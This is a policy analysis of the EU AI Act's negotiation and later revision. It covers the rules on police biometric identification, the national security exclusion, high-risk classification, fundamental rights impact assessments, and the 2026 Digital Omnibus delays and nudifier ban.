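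On 8 December the two delegations spent the day moving between technical meetings and separate rooms. The Council was prepared to accept more bans but to concede as little as possible where they affected security, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. The final text largely follows that line:

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
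| Live identification in public | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Suspects police may seek live | Warrant-list offences with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years | None | 16 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least 4 years |
| Emergency use | Request approval during or after use | None | Request approval within 24 hours |
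| Recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for police with court approval after a listed serious crime | High-risk, with approval for most targeted police searches |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | No specific ban | Ban, except for approved therapy with consent | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police data work |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
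| Untargeted scraping of face images | No specific ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |

Parliament won some stricter rules than those in the Council's December text. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods came off the list of offences, and the emergency deadline fell from 48 hours to 24. Police must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment even in an emergency, whereas the Council's text would have let them delay it. But the final Act also lets an independent administrative authority approve live use, while the Council's text had mentioned only judges. The Council's text had also provided for "systemic oversight and control" by the Commission and required annual reports on live use.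 The final Act kept only the reports.

The rule on recordings weakened after the political deal. According to the first reports, police could search them only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. A later draft from the Council presidency dropped the list of offences, according to the magazine of Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer. The final Act refers only to "a criminal offence". Svenja Hahn, a shadow rapporteur, still opposed the biometric compromise in January 2024, Table.Media reported.

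Only one of Parliament's four other bans in the table, the ban on scraping, came through unchanged. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* was particularly critical of the outcome on emotion recognition, because the ban no longer covered policing and migration, the two areas where the state has most power over people. The digital rights group also feared that schools or employers could use the safety exception to justify "aggression detection" software, which it said rates Black men as more aggressive than white men. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices address part of this concern by interpreting safety as the protection of life and health, not of property.

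### One armed robbery under three texts

A man robs a jewellery shop at gunpoint and escapes. Police have a clear picture of his face. They want to look for him on the city's live cameras first, then search the previous day's recordings to see where he came from.

Armed robbery is on the European Arrest Warrant list, so the Commission's proposal would have let police use the live cameras if national law allowed it and a court or independent authority approved. Police could have searched the recordings without approval under the AI Act, although data protection law and the high-risk requirements would have applied.

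Parliament's text would have ruled out the live search altogether. It would probably have ruled out searching the recordings as well, because armed robbery is not on the treaty's list of crimes. If the man belonged to a criminal gang, police could have argued that the robbery was organised crime, which is on the list, and asked a court for permission to search the recordings.

Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act allows police to use live biometric identification to search for an armed robbery suspect if the country's maximum sentence for the offence is at least four years, because Annex II lists "organised or armed robbery". National law must permit the use, and police need approval for each search. They must limit the search in time and area, and may use the system only to confirm the suspect's identity. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities, and they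 cannot take a decision that harms the suspect legally based on the match alone.

Under Article 26(10), whether police need approval to use biometric identification on the recordings depends on whether they already have a suspect. They need no approval to run an unknown robber's picture through a database to identify him, because the article exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. Once they have a suspect and want to trace his movements through the recordings, they must request approval in advance or within 48 hours. The same procedure would apply to a lesser crime such as bicycle theft.

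### The exclusion for national security

None of these conditions applies to an AI system used exclusively for national security. The Commission's proposal had excluded only military systems. The Council's December text excluded military and defence systems and protected governments' powers over national security in more general terms. Article 2(3) of the final Act explicitly lists national security as an excluded purpose, whoever does the work. The Act therefore does not apply to a private contractor running facial recognition solely for an intelligence service.

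Access Now warned that governments could escape the rules by describing an activity as national security. The word "exclusively" in the exemption limits this somewhat, because the Act applies again if police use the same system to investigate ordinary crime. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2020, in cases about communications data, that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. But people can't challenge a system in court unless they know about it, and intelligence services rarely disclose which systems they use.

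### Whether the exceptions defeat the ban

At the press conference after the deal, Breton described "a full ban" with only three exceptions, and Spain's negotiator, Carme Artigas, said there were no loopholes. Access Now replied that a ban with three exceptions was a guidebook for using the technology. Amnesty International (2023) had argued in June that no technical or legal safeguard could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights. On this view, scanning the crowd causes the harm, so even a judge's careful review of the reason for the scan makes little difference.

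Defenders of the compromise relied on those conditions to keep live use rare. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, had supported "strict guardrails" and use only in cases such as terrorism or missing children. The conditions reasonably address the fear that police will leave facial recognition running all the time, since each use needs its own purpose, area and period. They don't address Amnesty's objection, and they depend on courts refusing weak requests.

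Supervision is also weaker than the list of safeguards suggests. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, pointed out that police need not notify the supervisory authorities when they ask for approval, so an authority may learn of an operation only afterwards. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reported that the notice can leave out sensitive operational data. Police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

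Parliament gave up more on companies' use of live identification than on law enforcement's, although companies received less attention in the debate. It had proposed to ban live identification for everyone, but the final ban covers only law enforcement. The AI Act does not forbid a shop from scanning its customers' faces, but the shop has to comply with the high-risk rules and with data protection law, which is strict about biometric data.

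### Use since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines, published two days later, confirm that police may use live identification only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. Governments can adopt stricter rules. Denmark is not bound by the police provisions because of its opt-out from EU justice policy, and Ireland is only partly bound.

In July 2025, German police put the exceptions into practice in Frankfurt, where they began using live facial recognition on cameras around the main railway station under a Hesse state law. The law allows them to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people considered a terrorist threat, which are close to the purposes the EPP had defended in 2023. The cameras also scan everyone else in one of the busiest parts of the city, which is what the other groups had objected to. Sweden's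 government published plans for a national law in 2025.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that tested the limits of the ban. It enabled the authorities to prohibit Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a prohibited march is a petty offence that is not on the list in Annex II, so live identification would have been illegal under the AI Act. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system could return matches fast enough to count as live. If police instead compared photographs days later, the Act's weaker rules on recordings would cover the searches. Those are part of the high-risk rules, which had not yet begun to apply and which the Digital Omnibus then delayed.

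The reach of the ban therefore depends heavily on how long police have to wait before live footage counts as a recording. The Act treats short delays as "real-time" so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a delay must be. The guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed, which for a march could be the same evening.

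## High-risk systems, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the 2026 revision

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for police searches of recorded footage, credit scoring, exam marking or sorting job applications. Anyone who sells such a system has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, so companies have good reason to want their products outside the category.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

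The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system intended for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The rule was simple, but it also covered trivial software. On a broad reading, a tool that converts CVs into a common file format is part of recruitment, although it can hardly discriminate against anyone.

Under Amendments 234 to 237, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, a listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment). A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, or to the AI Office if it meant to sell in several countries. The authority would then have had three months to object. The provider could have started selling during that time, but would have faced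 a fine if it had misclassified the system.

Amendment 234 also required the Commission to publish guidelines on significant risk six months before the law entered into force. This was odd drafting, because a law cannot bind the Commission before it is in force.

More than 115 civil society organisations asked members of Parliament to restore the Commission's wording, according to BCSDN, a network of Balkan civil society groups. They argued that companies profit from understating the risks of their own systems. Parliament's notification procedure partly met this objection, but a provider that heard nothing for three months could go ahead, so the procedure worked only if the authorities had enough staff to read every notification in time.

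By October 2023 the negotiators were working on a different filter, which exempted systems that met certain conditions. Parliament's Legal Service criticised it. The press wrote of a negative legal opinion, but *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) reports, based on an access request, that the service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October. The service reportedly objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the strict rules applied to them, which would create legal uncertainty and could put similar systems in different categories.

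Parliament's negotiators kept the filter and added safeguards. As Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported, systems that profile people would always remain high-risk, authorities could reassess a system and fine its provider for misclassifying it, and the Commission could adjust the filter's conditions. The safeguards address abuse better than uncertainty, because a provider may still learn that an authority disagrees with its classification only after it has started selling the system.

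Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out the four conditions in the final Article 6(3). A system can escape the high-risk category if its purpose is one of these:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- Improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, for example a teacher whose marks suddenly depart from their usual level, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
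- Preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in the EU database, but it no longer has to notify an authority and wait for a possible objection. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement as well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the requirement but shortened the form.

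The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

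### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Parliament wanted deployers to assess each high-risk system in the setting where they planned to use it, because a developer can test its software but often cannot know how a customer will use it. A city, for example, might use the same risk-scoring program to decide which families to offer support or which to investigate for fraud. The Commission's proposal had contained no such duty.

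The final Act kept the idea but applied it to far fewer organisations, as the text in the European Commission's *Article 27* shows.

| Subject | Amendment 413 (June 2023) | Article 27 (final Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | All deployers of systems that are high-risk under Annex III, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
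| Contents | Purpose; place and period of use; people affected; compliance with fundamental rights law; foreseeable effects on rights; risks to marginalised groups; environmental harm; mitigation plan; oversight and complaints | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; people affected; specific risks; human oversight; what to do if harm occurs, including complaints |
| Consultation | Notify the authority and involve representatives of affected people, with six weeks to respond; voluntary for small and medium-sized firms | Not required |
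| No way to mitigate the harm | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the authority | No equivalent duty |
| Disclosure | Public authorities and the largest "gatekeeper" platforms publish a summary | Deployers notify the authority of the results; public authorities also register a summary |

The strongest part of Amendment 413 was the duty not to use a system if the deployer could not find "a detailed plan" to mitigate the harms. This duty was weaker than it looks because the deployer judged its own plan, so a company determined to use a system could probably have written one. The six-week consultation would have made this harder, because an equality body or a trade union could have pointed out what the plan missed.

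Computer Weekly reported that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted weak impact assessments among five fundamental flaws in the final Act. Enforcement is another weakness, because the Act's main list of finable breaches, as adopted in 2024, includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the assessment under Article 27. The penalty for skipping the assessment therefore depends on national law.

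### A private employer that screens CVs

A clothing chain with 400 employees buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software marks down applicants with career gaps, which disadvantages women who took time off to raise children.

Parliament's text covered this employer. Before first using the software, the chain would have had to assess its effects on applicants, notify the national authority and give bodies such as unions and equality organisations six weeks to comment. If somebody spotted the problem with career gaps, the chain could not have used the software without a plan to fix it, perhaps by removing dates from the CVs. Amendment 408 would also have required the chain to consult its workers' representatives.

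Under the final Act the software is still high-risk, and the developer cannot use the filter because ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling. The chain has to follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the software. But it does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service. A town council using the same software would have to do one.

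Data protection law may still require the chain to assess the risks of processing applicants' data. That assessment would partly overlap with a fundamental rights impact assessment, but the chain would not have to publish the result or ask an equality body for its view.

### Added uses, complaints and explanations

Parliament also lengthened the list of high-risk uses. The final list includes its entries for software that watches for cheating in exams and for systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour, though the latter excludes tools that campaigns use only for organisation and logistics. It also includes life and health insurance, which both Parliament and the Council had wanted, but leaves out Parliament's entry for forecasting migration.

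The recommender systems that choose what users see on the largest social media platforms did not stay on the high-risk list either. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required these companies to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Digital Omnibus later gave the Commission power to supervise AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, using the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act as the starting point. This links supervision under the two laws but does not make recommender systems high-risk.

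The final Act kept weaker versions of the rights to complain and to receive an explanation. If the clothing chain rejected an applicant because of the software's ranking, Parliament's text would have entitled her to an explanation of the software's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. Article 86 covers the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the input data, which she would have to request under data protection law.

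People can use their right to an explanation only if they know about it. Amendment 411 would have obliged deployers to tell them. The final Act puts that instruction in a recital (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), and recitals do not create duties of their own.

Parliament's proposed complaint procedure would have required the authority to keep complainants informed and let them go to court if it ignored them for three months. Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain, including organisations, so a campaign group can complain without representing an affected person. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the Act gives the complainant no right to an answer. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions, as Parliament had proposed.

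### Palmiotto's study of the negotiations

*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines how the protection of fundamental rights rose and fell between the proposal and the final text. It uses process tracing, which reconstructs the steps leading to an outcome to find what caused it. The article was published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in June 2025.

The study found that the trilogues were decisive for fundamental rights and that Parliament strengthened their protection. But the Council had the most influence in law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters they regard as central to the state.

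The history of the impact assessment fits this account only if the Commission's proposal is the baseline. Article 27 is a gain for Parliament compared with the 2021 proposal, which had no assessment, but a large loss compared with Parliament's June 2023 position, and that loss mainly benefited private companies rather than police or border guards. The choice of baseline may also explain why other legal scholars judged the same months more harshly. Friedl and Gil Gasiola wrote in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that decisions at the very end of the negotiations had squandered some of the Act's protective potential.

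### The committees reopen the law

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone them and simplify other parts of the Act (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The rapporteurs for IMCO and LIBE were Arba Kokalari of the EPP, who had voted against the original Act in committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew (European Parliament, 2026).

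The Commission wanted to decide when the high-risk duties would begin, depending on whether technical standards were ready, but no later than a set date. Kokalari and McNamara preferred fixed dates. *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that their February draft also restored companies' duty to promote AI literacy among their staff, which the Commission had wanted to turn into a task for governments.

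Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and the first trilogue took place the same day. The Council of the EU (2026) noted that the negotiators had agreed on most of the text by 17 April. The main remaining dispute was about products.

Annex I of the AI Act divides the EU's product-safety laws into two sections. Manufacturers of products in Section A, such as machinery, toys and medical devices, must directly meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and those of the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the high-risk requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the product laws. IMCO and LIBE proposed to abolish Section A and move its products to Section B.

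Supporters wanted to spare manufacturers from complying with two overlapping laws. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* objected that AI medical devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations attached to it. The concern was justified for as long as the medical device rules remained unrevised, and nobody could be sure how long revising them would take.

The trilogue at the end of April ended without a deal because of this question, after hours of talks. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Parliament's centre-right, with German backing, wanted to move the products, while several other governments and the centre-left opposed the move. Germany's coalition was divided. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but the Social Democratic lawmakers in his coalition had urged their European colleagues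 to resist any weakening of the Act's common rules.

With the August deadline approaching, the negotiators reached a compromise in May. Only machinery moved to Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the changes, explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties for Section A products if their own laws already offer equivalent protection. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

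The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March, and most of the difference was in abstentions rather than votes against. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
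|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The ban on "nudifier" systems

Parliament also used the revision to add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The Commission's proposal had not mentioned these apps. The committees' report proposed to prohibit systems that create such images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider had effective safeguards. The ban in the final law also covers child sexual abuse material.

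A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with its general image generator and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A person or company using the system breaks the ban only by creating the material on purpose. Cartoons and images made with the depicted adult's explicit consent remain legal.

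*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect. The ban's second part will be harder to enforce than the first, because an authority has to judge whether a provider's safeguards were adequate, and users keep finding ways around those safeguards.

### Arguments over the delay

The EU's legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that national authorities and testing arrangements were not ready. Standards matter because a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, each company would have had to decide for itself what counts as sufficiently representative data, for example, without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

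This is a good argument for postponing the duties of providers, but a less convincing one for postponing the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the omnibus also delayed. A town council can assess who its new software might harm without a technical standard, although without the delay it would have had to do so before receiving some of the information that providers must eventually supply.

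Industry critics thought the revision changed too little. Merz and much of the EPP had wanted to remove whole product sectors from the Act's direct rules, but succeeded only with machinery. A maker of AI medical devices will still have to comply with both the Act and medical device law, but at a later date. Osborne Clarke adds that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret one of the tests for regulated products broadly, which could cover more products than businesses had assumed.

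Civil society groups think the EU has gone too far. According to *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, they called the wider simplification programme "a euphemism for deregulation". Their criticism covers more than the high-risk delay, since the programme also includes changes to data protection and privacy law. But the delay will have effects beyond 2027, because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. If the CV software reaches the market in November 2027 and its developer does not significantly change the design, private employers can keep using it without the developer ever having to meet the high-risk requirements.
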